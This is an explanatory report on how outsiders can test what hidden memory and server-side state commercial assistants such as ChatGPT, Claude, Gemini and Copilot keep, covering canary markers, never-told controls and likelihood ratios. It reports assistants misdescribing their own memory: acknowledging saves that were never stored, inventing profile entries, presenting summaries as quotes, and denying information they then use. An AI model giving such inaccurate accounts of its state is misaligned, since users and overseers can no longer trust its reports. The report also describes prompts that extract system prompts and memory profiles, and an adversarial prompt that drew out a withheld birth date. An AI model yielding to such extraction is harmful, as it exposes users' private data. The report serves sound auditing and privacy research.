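# Testing claims about external memory and server-side tool state in deployed assistants

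## What does a deployed assistant keep that its users do not see?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot combines a language model, which produces the text, with a service that runs on the provider's servers. The service saves notes about the user, stores earlier replies, searches old conversations and the web, and runs code. Much of this does not appear on the user's screen. A user who wants to know whether a deleted note is gone, or whether the assistant opened the web page it cites, often has little evidence beyond the assistant's reply and the provider's help pages.

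People outside the providers have recently started to check such claims by experiment. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) describe *FORGETMENOT*, which uses data they collected in June and July 2026, as the first systematic privacy audit of long-term memory across several commercial assistants. Privacy is the usual motive, but hidden memory also spoils experiments with other aims. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) recounts asking ChatGPT to work out the location of a photograph, then having to start again because it already had his home town from earlier chats.

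### Where the continuity comes from

A language model is a large set of numbers (its weights) and a procedure that uses them to turn input into output. An ordinary chat does not change the weights, so the model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer guide calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless". In its example, a program asks the model for a joke, then asks why it is funny. The second question only makes sense if something supplies the joke again.

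The context is all the text and other input that the model receives for one reply. It includes parts the user never sees, such as the provider's standing instructions and the output of tools. The transcript is the part of the conversation that the user can see. Most problems in this subject come from confusing the context with the transcript.

External memory is information about a user or task that the service keeps outside the weights and supplies in later sessions. The weights hold knowledge from training that is the same for every user of the model, such as that Leeds is a city in England or that many Thai dishes contain fish sauce. Jarin and colleagues note that a provider has to retrain or edit the model to remove something from the weights, but can remove contextual memory by letting it expire or filtering it out. Remembered information may still influence the weights, because OpenAI's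 *Memory in ChatGPT* allows chats and remembered information from personal accounts to be used to improve models unless the user switches that off. Information used this way would reach a later model, not the next conversation.

A running model also holds temporary numerical state, mainly intermediate results computed from the context so far (the key-value cache), so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. If the service deletes these results, it can compute them again from the same context, so they are not a separate record of the user.

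### One request, step by step

Suppose a user in Leeds types "find a restaurant I would like". The transcript gains six words, none of which describes her taste.

In March she typed "remember that I'm vegetarian", and the service wrote a short note, called a saved memory, to a dedicated store. She may have seen a notice when this happened, such as the "Memory updated" message in Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot. Many products also have a memory page in their settings, where she can read and delete saved memories. Assistants also write these notes unprompted, and Jarin and colleagues cite earlier research in which users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. She does not see the service copy the note into the context. In Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger worked out that ChatGPT did this in spring 2025 by putting the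 notes in a dated, numbered list inside the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

If a user complains in passing that a restaurant was too loud to talk in, chat-history memory can bring that detail back even if she never asked the assistant to remember it. Chat-history memory is information the service draws from past conversations, by summary or by search, and supplies in new ones.

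In 2025, ChatGPT kept a summarized profile of each user. Rehberger's Embrace The Red lists sections on the user's preferences, past topics and personal details, plus roughly 40 recent chats that included everything the user had typed but none of the replies. Another section held data the user had not typed. Willison found the age of his account, his average message length, and a count of messages tagged as "bad interaction quality" in his. Neither man could view the profile on a page, so both asked ChatGPT to print it. Rehberger found some invented entries in the output, so the general layout, which he checked on two accounts, deserves more trust than any single entry.

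Claude instead began every conversation in September 2025 with no memory of earlier ones, and had two tools for searching the user's actual past chats, as Willison reported. Users can notice a search more easily than a summary silently added to the context, because a search of old chats appears in the conversation as a tool call, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, while the summary leaves no such trace.

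Ten minutes ago, in the same conversation, our user gave a budget and the assistant suggested three places. She can scroll up and read that exchange, but the service still has to put it back into the context. The stored version may also include things she can't see, such as tool calls and their outputs. OpenAI keeps response objects for 30 days by default, and a developer's program can send a reference to an earlier response instead of the whole history. Some of the stored reasoning reaches the developer only in encrypted form.

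The assistant then searches the web. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a query, such as dietary preferences in a restaurant search. So the assistant might send "quiet vegetarian restaurant Leeds" to a search engine even though the user typed none of those words today. The provider's fetcher, the program that requests web pages for the assistant, may then contact a restaurant's site, or the service may use a cached copy, in which case the restaurant's server records nothing. The user sees some links, but whether she also sees the query depends on the product.

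Memory can also leave the provider's servers through other tools. As a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails and counted a leak whenever an email arrived containing a personal detail that was absent from the current session. The leakage rate was 31.9%.

Finally she reads the answer, a recommendation for a quiet vegetarian place, perhaps with a label that names its sources. These labels help but are not complete records. OpenAI warns that its Sources list may omit factors that shaped a response, so a missing label does not rule out memory. Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that Gemini may display its "Your saved info" label incorrectly, so even when that label appears, it does not quite prove that memory was used.

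### What the four main products offer

All four combine notes about the user with some use of past chats, but they divide the two differently, and the arrangement keeps changing. ChatGPT now has a legacy version of memory, which keeps a list of individual saved memories, and an "improved" version, which continually updates a broader summary. Some users can switch between them. Anthropic has moved most users from a daily summary of their chats to separate topics that Claude saves during the conversation.

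Google keeps two layers of user data, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. A setting called Keep Activity saves the chats themselves, and Memory builds a profile from them. Until recently, users could see little of that profile. Jarin and colleagues, testing in the summer, found that Gemini showed none of the details they had planted. In November Google began to roll out a Memory summary page, officially for US adults on a paid plan, although *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked in a browser on a free account outside the US. According to Engadget, Gemini generates the list of major details when the user opens the page, so users may be reading a new summary of the stored profile rather than the profile itself.

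| Product | Notes about the user | Past chats | What the user can inspect | According to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, or a continually updated summary | Used when relevant, with no separate storage limit | Memory summary or list; Sources under some replies | OpenAI |
| Claude | Topics, saved during the chat | Searchable on paid plans | All topics, in settings; searches appear as tool calls | Anthropic |
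| Gemini | Profile built from chats, open to editing | Saved while Keep Activity is on | Memory summary, for eligible accounts | Engadget |
| Copilot (personal account) | Details from conversations, plus items the user asks it to remember | Kept for 18 months and used for personalization | The reply to "What do you know about me?" | Microsoft |

The second-to-last column matters most to a tester. Anthropic promises that users can see exactly what Claude remembers about them. OpenAI makes no such promise, and states that ChatGPT's summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources it does not display individually. For the personal version of Copilot, Microsoft tells users to check a change to memory by asking Copilot again, so the check relies on the assistant's own reply.

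In ChatGPT, Claude and the workplace version of Copilot, a saved memory can also remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. Data from other services may enter the context too. ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, Google lets Gemini use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data, and Copilot can use activity from Bing, MSN and Edge. A detail that the user never typed into a chat may therefore have an innocent source.

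Any report of a test result needs to include the date, subscription plan and country. Meta AI and Perplexity both dropped long-term memory during Jarin and colleagues' study, so the researchers had to exclude both assistants.

### Stored, retrieved, influential, executed

"It remembered that I'm vegetarian" can mean any of four things.

1. The service stored the information: a copy exists somewhere outside the weights.
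2. The service retrieved it, which is to say put it into the context for a particular reply.
3. The information influenced the answer, so that without it the answer would have been different.
4. The service executed an operation, such as writing the note, running the search or deleting a record.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. A stored note can go unused, since OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. A retrieved note can have no effect on the reply, as when our user asks about bicycle repairs with "vegetarian" in the context. Influence is the hardest to show from a single reply. Many restaurants in Leeds serve vegetarian food, so an assistant with no memory of her might have named the same one.

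In a better case, Willison uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT cited both the setting of the photograph and his earlier mentions of the town. The town also appeared in the profile he later extracted, so ChatGPT probably retrieved it from memory, and the memory probably influenced the picture. But the photograph itself might have suggested a coastal town, so he would have needed to run the same request repeatedly with memory on and off to be sure.

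An assistant's acknowledgement that it saved a detail may not match what it stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin and colleagues pasted in text that contained cues such as "remember" and recorded how often each assistant acknowledged saving the details. They then deleted the chats and checked which details remained. Gemini acknowledged 82.3% of the saves on average, but the researchers could find only 44.6% of the details afterwards. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, with 74.4% acknowledged and 84.3% found. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a detail counted as found if any one of several checks turned it up, but they differ enough that nobody should treat "I've saved that" as proof of a stored note, or silence as proof that there is none.

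The same study shows how easily the first two claims can be confused. It counts a detail as stored if the detail appears on the memory page or if the assistant discloses it under direct questioning. But the assistant must retrieve a detail before disclosing it, so if the service holds a note that is not on the memory page and does not retrieve it that day, the study counts the note as not stored. Its storage figures are therefore closer to a minimum.

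### Four places to look from

An ordinary account holder uses the deployed product and sees the memory page, notices and personalized answers for her own account. Anthropic says that on business plans, even the organization's owners cannot view a member's individual memories. The account holder also knows which of the assistant's notes are true and what she never told it, information that no server holds.

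A developer who uses the API, the interface through which programs call the model, has an exact copy of what she sent. She can control the input far more tightly than someone typing into an app, and she can inspect the output item by item. But she generally cannot test the consumer memory features, because the APIs do not include them. Jarin and colleagues therefore had to automate a web browser, logging in by hand and solving the CAPTCHAs themselves, and the data collection took about 400 hours. If a developer sends the restaurant request through the API and gets a steakhouse, she has learned nothing about whether ChatGPT would have used the vegetarian note. Nor can she conclude anything about the API from a leak found in ChatGPT's memory. The same caution applies to much of the earlier research on memory attacks, which tested systems that the researchers had built themselves.

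The owner of a website sees the requests that reach her server, with their times and headers. The account holder has only the assistant's citations to go by, and the provider's record shows what its fetcher sent, not what reached the server. But the website owner cannot tell which user prompted a request unless the address reveals it, and she cannot see what the model did with the page.

Anyone with access to the provider's logs can look up what the service wrote, retrieved, placed in the context, executed or deleted, if the service recorded it. Outsiders cannot see the full context for a given reply. The logs alone do not show whether a note influenced a reply, because a note can be in the context without changing anything. Logs also expire. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so if someone disputes a deletion two months later, those logs may be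 gone.

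## What makes a test of hidden state count as evidence?

An outsider without the provider's logs has to infer from the assistant's behaviour what the service stored and retrieved. Our user in Leeds learns very little from a restaurant recommendation alone, but much more if the reply contains something only she could have supplied.

### The marker and the control

A marker, which many papers call a canary, is an unguessable value that a tester plants so that its reappearance shows that information passed from one place to another. Suppose our user randomly generates a six-digit number, 604417, tells the assistant in one chat that it is her allotment reference, and later asks for the reference in a new chat. If the assistant answers 604417, something carried the number from the first chat to the second. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) used the same method on web pages in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*,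 planting codes to show that a service had read a page and had not guessed its contents.

She also needs a never-told control, an account that she treats like the test account except that she never gives it the number. The control shows how often the right answer turns up without any memory of it. That should never happen with a random six-digit number, so a success in the control points to a fault in the test, such as a question that contains the answer. If she tests a fact that a model might guess, the control measures how often it guesses correctly, which she would otherwise have to assume.

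The control account should hold the same conversations with only the fact missing. If the test account has a long chat about allotments and the control is empty, the assistant has more to guess from in the test account. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies secrets in fine-tuning data, recommends testing both with the secret hidden and with it replaced, while keeping the surrounding text the same. Replacement suits memory tests well because our user can give each of two accounts a different number and use each account as the other's control.

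An easier check needs only one account. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for diagnosing memory systems, includes questions about things the user never mentioned, which the system should decline to answer. This shows how readily a system invents answers, but not how often it would guess a particular fact correctly by chance.

Jarin and colleagues gave their invented users rare but plausible details, so that a correct answer would point to memory rather than general knowledge. But their 83 attributes also include gender and marital status, which a model can often guess, and they describe no control in which the assistant was never told the details. In the experiment where Gemini sent emails, they reason that a detail missing from the current session can only have come from long-term memory. This is convincing for a mother's maiden name, but much less so for gender, which the assistant could infer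 from a first name.

The marker must also be something the service will store. Anthropic says Claude never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks, so a test with a fake passport number would measure the filter instead of the memory. Random words are safer. If a program picks "Walnut" and "Ferry" from separate lists of 1,000 words, and our user says her quiz team is called Walnut Ferry, a guesser has only a one in a million chance of getting the name right.

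Words are also easier to score than numbers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, discarded every match on a number because chatbots round figures and mention dates for unrelated reasons. They also discarded matches where one marker was part of another, such as "Port" in "West Port".

### How strong is a result?

The strength of a result depends on how much better one explanation predicts it than the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

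likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the state exists) ÷ (probability of the result if it does not)

"The state" here means that information from the first chat is available to the second. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The numbers in the next three examples are invented.

Suppose an assistant gets one guess at a six-digit code and correctly answers 604417. Without memory, the chance of this is one in a million. If the chance with memory is one half, a correct answer is 0.5 ÷ 0.000001, or 500,000, times as likely with memory as without it. Someone who had put the odds of memory at 1 to 1,000 should now put them at 500 to 1.

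But one in a million is only the chance of a lucky guess. If one test in a hundred goes wrong because the tester pasted the number into the new chat or reopened the old one by mistake, the denominator is about 0.01 and the ratio falls to 50. A longer code would not prevent these mistakes. Once the chance of a lucky guess is negligible, the tester should work on improving the procedure, for instance by recording the whole session.

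An accidental match becomes more likely with more guesses, or with more markers that would count as a match. A thousand guesses at the same code have about one chance in a thousand of including it. Seiden and colleagues put the chance of an accidental match at about one in 1,000 for a single marker, but that is the chance of matching one particular visitor's marker. Their smallest pool held 4,761 values, and each site had 592 distinct visitors on average, all with their own values. A made-up value from that pool would therefore match at least one visitor about one time in eight. They ignored single matches and required at least two pointing to the same visitor. For two made-up values from pools of that size, the chance is roughly one in 38,000.

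Suppose a tester tells the assistant that she is divorced in one account but not in a control account. She then runs 80 trials in each, asking it to choose between single, married, divorced and widowed. A random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The assistant answers correctly 28 times (35%) in the first account and 20 times (25%) in the control.

The assistant is correct in 28 of 80 trials on one account and 20 of 80 on the other, a difference of 0.10. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six if both accounts had the same underlying rate, so the gap may not mean that the assistant remembers something. This estimate uses the pooled rate of 48 correct out of 160, or 30%, which gives the difference a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/80 + 1/80)), about 0.072. The observed difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

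The likelihood ratio is just as modest. Even under the memory hypothesis that fits best, with true rates of exactly 35% and 25%, the data are only about 2.6 times as probable as under a shared rate of 30%. She would need about 330 trials per account for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% threshold. A single exact answer to the six-digit question would have been stronger evidence.

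The calculation also assumes that the 80 trials are independent, which they may not be. If all 80 are new chats in one account, they all depend on whether the service happened to store one note. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about the product rather than one account should spread the trials over many accounts.

If the assistant fails to produce the marker in 40 independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true recall rate is below about 7%. With a recall rate of *p*, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this bound, here 7.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 trials, all of them failures.

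The bound applies only to that way of asking. In one of Jarin and colleagues' examples, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when asked directly, but disclosed it in response to an adversarial prompt.

The bound also applies to recall, not storage. If a stored marker would be recalled half the time, the chance of 40 failures is about one in a trillion, so they are overwhelming evidence against storage. If it would be recalled only 2% of the time, 40 failures would happen 45% of the time even if the marker were stored, so they are very weak evidence against storage.

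Before reading much into a failure, the tester needs some idea of how often her question retrieves the information when it is there. She can plant another marker, confirm that it appears on the memory page, and ask for it in the same words. This positive control is imperfect, because the service may retrieve notes the user can see more easily than hidden ones, but it is much better than assuming a rate.

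### Why success and failure prove different things

If the assistant returns the marker and the tester has ruled out her own mistakes, she knows that some path runs from the first chat to the second, but not which one. The service may have put a saved memory into the context, searched the old chat, or used a summary that never appears on the memory page. If she kept her test notes in a connected Gmail account or in her ChatGPT file library, the assistant may have found the marker there. The source label under the reply and the assistant's own explanation can't establish which path was used, since either may be wrong.

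A failure has more possible explanations, and only one of them is that the service stored nothing.

The service may have stored the value without retrieving it. *MemAudit* (2026) tested what an evaluator could reconstruct about a simulated user from an agent's accumulated memory. The evaluator recovered substantially more from the full store than from the few top-ranked records that a search returned. Which system did best also depended on the type of access. The setting was synthetic, but commercial assistants that search for relevant records face the same problem, since a badly worded question can miss a stored record.

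The service may also have retrieved the value and the model left it out of the reply. Seiden and colleagues list truncation, randomness and how the product presents web data as reasons a chatbot might not repeat a marker from a page it has accessed. A privacy rule may also stop the model from repeating personal details. In Jarin and colleagues' adversarial tests, Gemini cited privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of cases.

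A tester should label "I don't have that", "I can't share that", "I remember it but won't repeat it" and a wrong number separately, as Jarin and colleagues did, instead of scoring every reply as just "right" or "wrong". A refusal is not evidence that the assistant lacks the secret, and it isn't good evidence that the assistant has stored it either, because a model can refuse to reveal a secret it doesn't have. If the assistant refuses just as often in a control where it was never told the secret, the refusals are not evidence about memory.

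### Separating the paths

To find out which store supplied the marker, the tester can switch saved memories and chat history on and off independently, which gives four combinations. She plants the marker with both on, waits, sets the switches, and asks about the marker in fresh chats. The last column of the table gives invented results from 20 chats per combination.

| Saved memories | Chat history | If the marker comes back, it came through | Returned |
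|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Another path, or a switch that doesn't work | 0 of 20 |
| On | Off | Saved memories, if the switch for chat history works | 13 of 20 |
| Off | On | Chat history, if the switch for saved memories works | 2 of 20 |
| On | On | Either or both | 14 of 20 |

In these results, saved memories account for most of the recall. If the marker is a random six-digit number, guessing would almost never produce even one of the two successes with only chat history on, so there is a second path, which this question seldom triggers. The zero out of 20 in the top row doesn't rule out recall, because it is compatible with a recall rate of up to about 14%.

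The inference depends on the provider's switches working as documented on the help page, which an outsider cannot check directly. Her closest check is the row with both switches off. If the marker appears there, she cannot tell whether a switch is broken or the marker arrived by a path she had not considered.

Not every product allows all four combinations. Claude does on paid plans, which have separate switches for searching past chats and for memory. Of the two options Anthropic offers for memory, the tester wants to pause it, which keeps the notes without using them, rather than reset it, which deletes them.

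In ChatGPT, turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, so a tester cannot test chat history alone. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists the available settings as saved memories alone, both, or neither. But in *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some users complain that the separate switch for chat history disappeared after an update, so they could no longer keep saved memories on with chat history off.

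Gemini users with Personal Intelligence may be able to turn it off for a single chat. Google says that this excludes past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps all at once, so a tester can compare a chat where all three are available with one where none are.

If there is no switch to turn off a source of state, a tester can delete its contents instead. Jarin and colleagues isolated saved memories by deleting the chats and keeping the memories. To approximate the reverse, a ChatGPT user could delete the saved memory and keep the chat. But if the marker then came back, she would not know whether it came from the chat or from a saved memory whose deletion had not taken effect.

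Using a separate account for each combination of settings is safer than switching the settings back and forth in one account. When a ChatGPT user turns chat history off, OpenAI schedules the information it has derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. When she turns memory back on, the service may create new memories from chats still in her history. The account is then no longer in its original state.

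### What spoils the test

The marker must not appear anywhere else in the account, such as in the custom instructions or the account name, which ChatGPT may use when chat history is on. Jarin and colleagues kept their account details separate from their invented users' attributes for this reason. The marker should also be mundane. OpenAI says that turning memory off does not stop certain safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, so a planted detail about self-harm might carry over even with memory off.

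One trial can also contaminate the next. If the assistant answers 604417 in the first trial, that reply is now in a past chat, and in the second trial the assistant may retrieve it from there instead of from the original conversation. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with web pages and solved it by planting several codes on a page and asking for a different one each time, so that a later answer could not come from an earlier one. A memory tester can do the same with several facts in the original chat.

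ChatGPT's temporary chats offer another way to avoid this problem. They do not create or update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether the chat may use existing ones. A tester can therefore ask the same question in personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats without adding to the stored memories.

Testing too soon can cause false failures. Claude's older memory system, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, updates its summary only every 24 hours. If our user planted her marker there and asked for it an hour later, she might find nothing, even though it could appear by the next morning. Google says that changes to data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deleting memories before testing again. *Unmasking the Secret Code* recommends reporting the delay before evaluation. It would also help to test memory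 after several different delays, using a fresh marker each time.

Products also change during a study, sometimes without notice. If a tester runs all her memory-on trials in the first week and all her memory-off trials in the second, an update over the weekend could look like an effect of the memory setting. She can guard against this by alternating between accounts and settings on the same day, and by repeating an early trial at the end.

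Finally, large studies often use another language model to grade the replies, and its mistakes can matter a great deal when real recall is rare. Jarin and colleagues compared two such judges with human labels on 500 replies. GPT-4.1, which they used for their final results, was right 99% of the time, and a smaller model 94%. If 20 of 1,000 replies really contain a remembered detail, and the judge errs on 1% of replies whether or not they contain one, it will find nearly all of the 20 but also flag about 10 of the other 980, so a third of its reported hits will be false. With a 6% error rate, about three-quarters will be. For an exact marker, a text search is enough. For looser facts, a person should read every hit, and the judge should also grade replies from the never-told control, without any indication of which account each reply came from.

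## Can an assistant be believed about its own memory?

Our user could ask the assistant to print everything in its context about her, instead of testing one planted fact at a time. Several people investigated ChatGPT and Claude this way in 2025, when OpenAI had published little about how its new chat-history memory worked.

The method can work because the context reaches the model largely as text, and a model can copy text. But the model has no information about how the service chose that text unless the context explains it, and it can't read notes the service left out. So an assistant may copy a note accurately but guess at how it got there.

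Sometimes the context does contain an explanation. In February 2024, Willison got ChatGPT to print its instructions for `bio`, the tool that saves memories (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). According to those instructions, saved information would appear in the "model set context" of later conversations. A year later, Rehberger of Embrace The Red found the saved memories under that heading.

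In *How ChatGPT Memory Works*, Hayes (2025) asked ChatGPT to remember that he was a software engineer and then that he was not. ChatGPT refused to save the contradiction, which it attributed to a "contradiction flag" and to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This sort of answer is less reliable because Hayes could observe the refusal but not the mechanism behind it. He notes that the system could work just as well without embeddings.

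A model also can't reliably confirm whether its list of memories is complete, because it sees only what the service has put in the context. Willison (2026), in *llm-memory*, reproduces the prompt that Anthropic offers to people moving their memories from another assistant to Claude. It asks the other assistant to list every memory, which is sensible, but then asks it to confirm whether the list is complete.

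### What ChatGPT printed

Rehberger's printouts had six sections: saved memories, response preferences, highlights of past topics, "helpful user insights", recent conversations and interaction metadata. His main account had 15 preferences, 8 past topics and 14 insights. A second account, which he had barely used until a few weeks earlier, had no past topics and only "Nothing yet" under insights. If ChatGPT had been making up plausible profiles, it would probably have made one up for the second account too.

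The metadata is the easiest section to check because the user can measure much of it herself. Embrace The Red shows entries for the browser version, dark mode, the local hour and a page measuring 664 by 1302 pixels. A model is very unlikely to guess those dimensions.

Willison printed his own profile with a prompt that was already circulating. The prompt named four of the headings, so ChatGPT's returning them proved little. The metadata under the headings is better evidence. Both Rehberger's and Willison's included the odd model label "gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116", which accounted for 10% of past conversations on one of Rehberger's accounts and 9% on Willison's. ChatGPT is unlikely to have invented the same string for two unrelated accounts, so the service was probably filling in a common template.

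Even so, some of the text was wrong. Willison's profile listed him as active on "2 days in the last 1 day" and 8 days in the last 7. The printout doesn't show whether OpenAI's software miscounted or ChatGPT miscopied the numbers.

### How false entries get in

When Rehberger asked for the whole system prompt, ChatGPT sometimes listed items under saved memories that belonged to later sections. This kind of error is easy to miss because the content is genuine. Suppose our user once mentioned a canal boat in passing, and ChatGPT lists it as a saved memory. She recognises the fact but can't find it on her memory page. She might conclude that the page leaves out a saved memory, when ChatGPT has put a line from her recent chats in the wrong list.

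Other entries had no such source. One overview of Rehberger's context included "3 memory-wipe events" that never happened. He suspects that ChatGPT inferred them from recent chats in which he had discussed memory.

Hayes found that ChatGPT could accurately quote his messages from up to about two weeks earlier. It summarized older messages but presented the summaries as quotes. When he asked for the full record of his interest in cryptocurrency, he received an entry about Ethereum trading with a "medium" confidence level. ChatGPT's reply described the record as a paraphrase. Every confidence tag in Rehberger's printouts, by contrast, read "high". The entry may reflect something real, but its official-looking format is no reason to treat it as a copy of a stored record.

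An accurate copy can also contain a false statement. Khemani (2026), in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, found that his ChatGPT profile listed overlapping trips to Thailand and Turkey. He had discussed the two countries as alternatives, then gone to Thailand, and he has never been to Turkey. The background process that wrote the profile probably recorded a possible trip as a real one. A tester who finds a false entry therefore still has to determine whether the error was in the stored text or arose when the assistant printed it.

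### Grading a printout

A tester needs to prepare before asking for the printout. Our user could ask the assistant to save the name of her quiz team, Walnut Ferry, and check that it appears on the memory page. In a separate chat, she could mention a boat called Velvet Anchor without asking the assistant to remember it, and check that it isn't on the page. If the printout then lists the boat under saved memories, she has found the misplacement that Rehberger described.

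She then makes the same request in perhaps ten fresh chats. If she is testing ChatGPT, she uses personalized temporary chats, because ordinary chats can leave traces of the test in the profile. Rehberger's own profile, for example, included his repeated tests of the system's memory with made-up keywords as a past topic. She also makes the request in one or two ordinary chats, in case the service supplies a different context there.

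Our user could ask the assistant to print a memory section that doesn't exist, under a plausible heading such as "travel history notes". If the assistant fills it with entries, she knows that it will invent entries to fit a heading, and she should trust the real sections less. She should make this request in a separate chat so that the false heading doesn't affect the other printouts.

She compares the printouts line by line. Exact wording matters more than general similarity, because a model improvising about a keen gardener will mention gardening every time but probably in different words. The results below are invented.

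| Line in the printout | Printed in | On the memory page? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz team is Walnut Ferry | 10 of 10 chats, same wording | Yes | A saved memory, copied correctly |
| Owns a boat called Velvet Anchor (under saved memories) | 3 of 10 | No | Real content in the wrong list |
| Enjoys cycling, which she never mentioned | 2 of 10, different wording | No | Probably invented |
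| Prefers short answers with a recommendation first | 10 of 10, same wording | No | Probably in the context, from a source the page doesn't show |

The last line is the most interesting, but it needs the most care because many people prefer short answers. She should check whether the assistant produces the same sentence in the control account, where it was never given the information. If it does, the line may come from instructions that apply to every user or from a general tendency of the model.

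Agreement across chats is good evidence that a line is in the context, though weaker than a simple calculation suggests. If the assistant wrongly printed a particular line 20% of the time, and each chat were independent, the chance of the same error in all of five chats would be about 0.03%. But the chats share a model, a request and most of their context, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the others. Changing the wording of the request helps, as does asking for one section at a time. Rehberger found that printouts in ChatGPT's canvas, a separate document pane, were typically less accurate.

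If Claude prints a line that its memory page doesn't show, the mismatch is worth investigating. The same mismatch in ChatGPT means little, because its memory summary is presented as incomplete.

A missing line in the printout is also weak evidence that a detail isn't stored. Khemani sometimes had to retry, or switch the model's thinking mode, before ChatGPT would print his profile at all. And a request for everything can miss details that a specific question brings out.

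### A ready-made summary or a search?

If all ten printouts agree, our user has good reason to believe that the text was in the context, but she still doesn't know whether the service wrote it days ago or assembled it when she pressed Enter. The model would receive and print the same text either way, so the likelihood ratio between the two designs is 1, and repeating the request doesn't change it.

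Willison first guessed that ChatGPT searched his old chats for relevant passages. After reading Rehberger, he concluded that it kept a summary and inserted it into every new chat. The printouts support this, since they contain finished descriptions of the user that cover months of conversations. Rehberger also asked ChatGPT about three specific conversations from about a year earlier, and it recalled none of them. He took this as a sign that it couldn't search the history.

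Three failures alone don't show much. A search that found such conversations 63% of the time would still miss three in a row about one time in twenty. A service could also search only recent chats. Or it could run the search before passing the message to the model and put the results under the same headings, in which case the user would see no tool call and the model would have no search tool to report.

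Hayes proposed that ChatGPT converts each message to an embedding, finds similar messages from the past two weeks and adds them to the context, with summaries covering anything older. His evidence was that ChatGPT could find and quote a recent message when given a description of its content, but not an old one.

Rehberger's design would produce the same pattern. Someone who starts three chats a day fills the roughly 40 places for recent chats in just under two weeks. The model could then find the right message by reading that list, without searching, and older messages would remain only as summaries. Both designs also fit Hayes's finding that ChatGPT reproduced his messages much better than its replies.

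A tester could have started 50 one-line chats in an afternoon to check whether the limit was a number of chats or a period of time. If ChatGPT could no longer quote yesterday's messages, the limit was probably a number of chats; otherwise, a period of time was more likely. Another test is to open several chats on unrelated subjects and print the same section in each. Entries that change with the subject suggest a search, while identical entries suggest a prepared list, at least for that section, though a search might be adding results elsewhere.

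The same method has suggested even stranger designs. In *Field Notes from working with a Semi-Amnesiac Oracle*, j0lian describes working with ChatGPT soon after the 2025 update and seeing it deny having any information on a subject, then recall the details in the same reply. ChatGPT called this "latent associative reactivation". j0lian considered an ordinary search most plausible, but also wondered whether stored embeddings were influencing its word choice without any old text entering the context. A simpler explanation for the denial is enough, since a model can write "I have no information on this" by mistake and then use text that was in its context all along.

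The evidence on Claude was better because some of it didn't depend on Claude's own account. Willison's *Claude Memory* (2025) quotes Khemani's conclusion that Claude started with a blank slate and searched old chats when needed. Willison confirmed the two search tools by asking Claude to list them, but the interface also showed the searches as they happened. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* similarly reported at the launch that Claude used past chats only when the user asked.

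Confirming that Claude started with a blank slate was harder than confirming the search. If Claude printed no profile, there may have been none, or Claude may have left it out. A tester can learn more by planting a marker, opening a new chat, and asking a question that the marker would help answer, without mentioning earlier conversations. If Claude uses the marker and no tool call appears, either the service had already put the marker in the context or Claude ran a search that the interface didn't show.

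### Which descriptions still hold?

On the day Khemani published the description of Claude as a blank slate, Anthropic announced a memory summary that users could view and edit, at first for Team and Enterprise plans. The description therefore no longer applied to Claude in general. Willison's plan didn't include the feature, so his tests could not have found it.

OpenAI later confirmed part of Rehberger's inference about ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, a background process had been writing memories from users' chat history since April 2025. *Dreaming* doesn't confirm the six sections or that the whole profile enters every chat. It also introduces a new version of the system, so the 2025 section names and counts are best treated as describing the earlier version.

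Rehberger's conclusion that ChatGPT couldn't search old chats no longer holds. Khemani reports that ChatGPT has since gained a tool that searches past conversations and returns summarized results. By his account, ChatGPT and Claude had converged by 2026 on combining a running profile with search. He put ChatGPT's profile at almost 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, and Claude's at about 1,000 tokens. He accepts that outside investigations can't rule out a hidden search system.

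He says that a model writes the visible summary on ChatGPT's new memory page from an underlying profile, which is itself a summary of the chats. If he is right, a printout of the profile could differ from the text on the page even when both are accurate, so a tester should compare their facts rather than their wording.

His account of Claude is already partly out of date, because most users no longer have the daily summary it describes. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the newer system has a short file for each topic, and a correction to one file applies to every later conversation. The correction would apply whether the service loads all the files at the start of each chat or only the ones that seem relevant.

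## What do data exports show about stored memories?

A data export is better evidence of what stored records say than a printout written by the model, which can misplace or invent entries. The provider's software copies the records straight into the export files, although the provider still decides which records to include.

### The right of access and data donation

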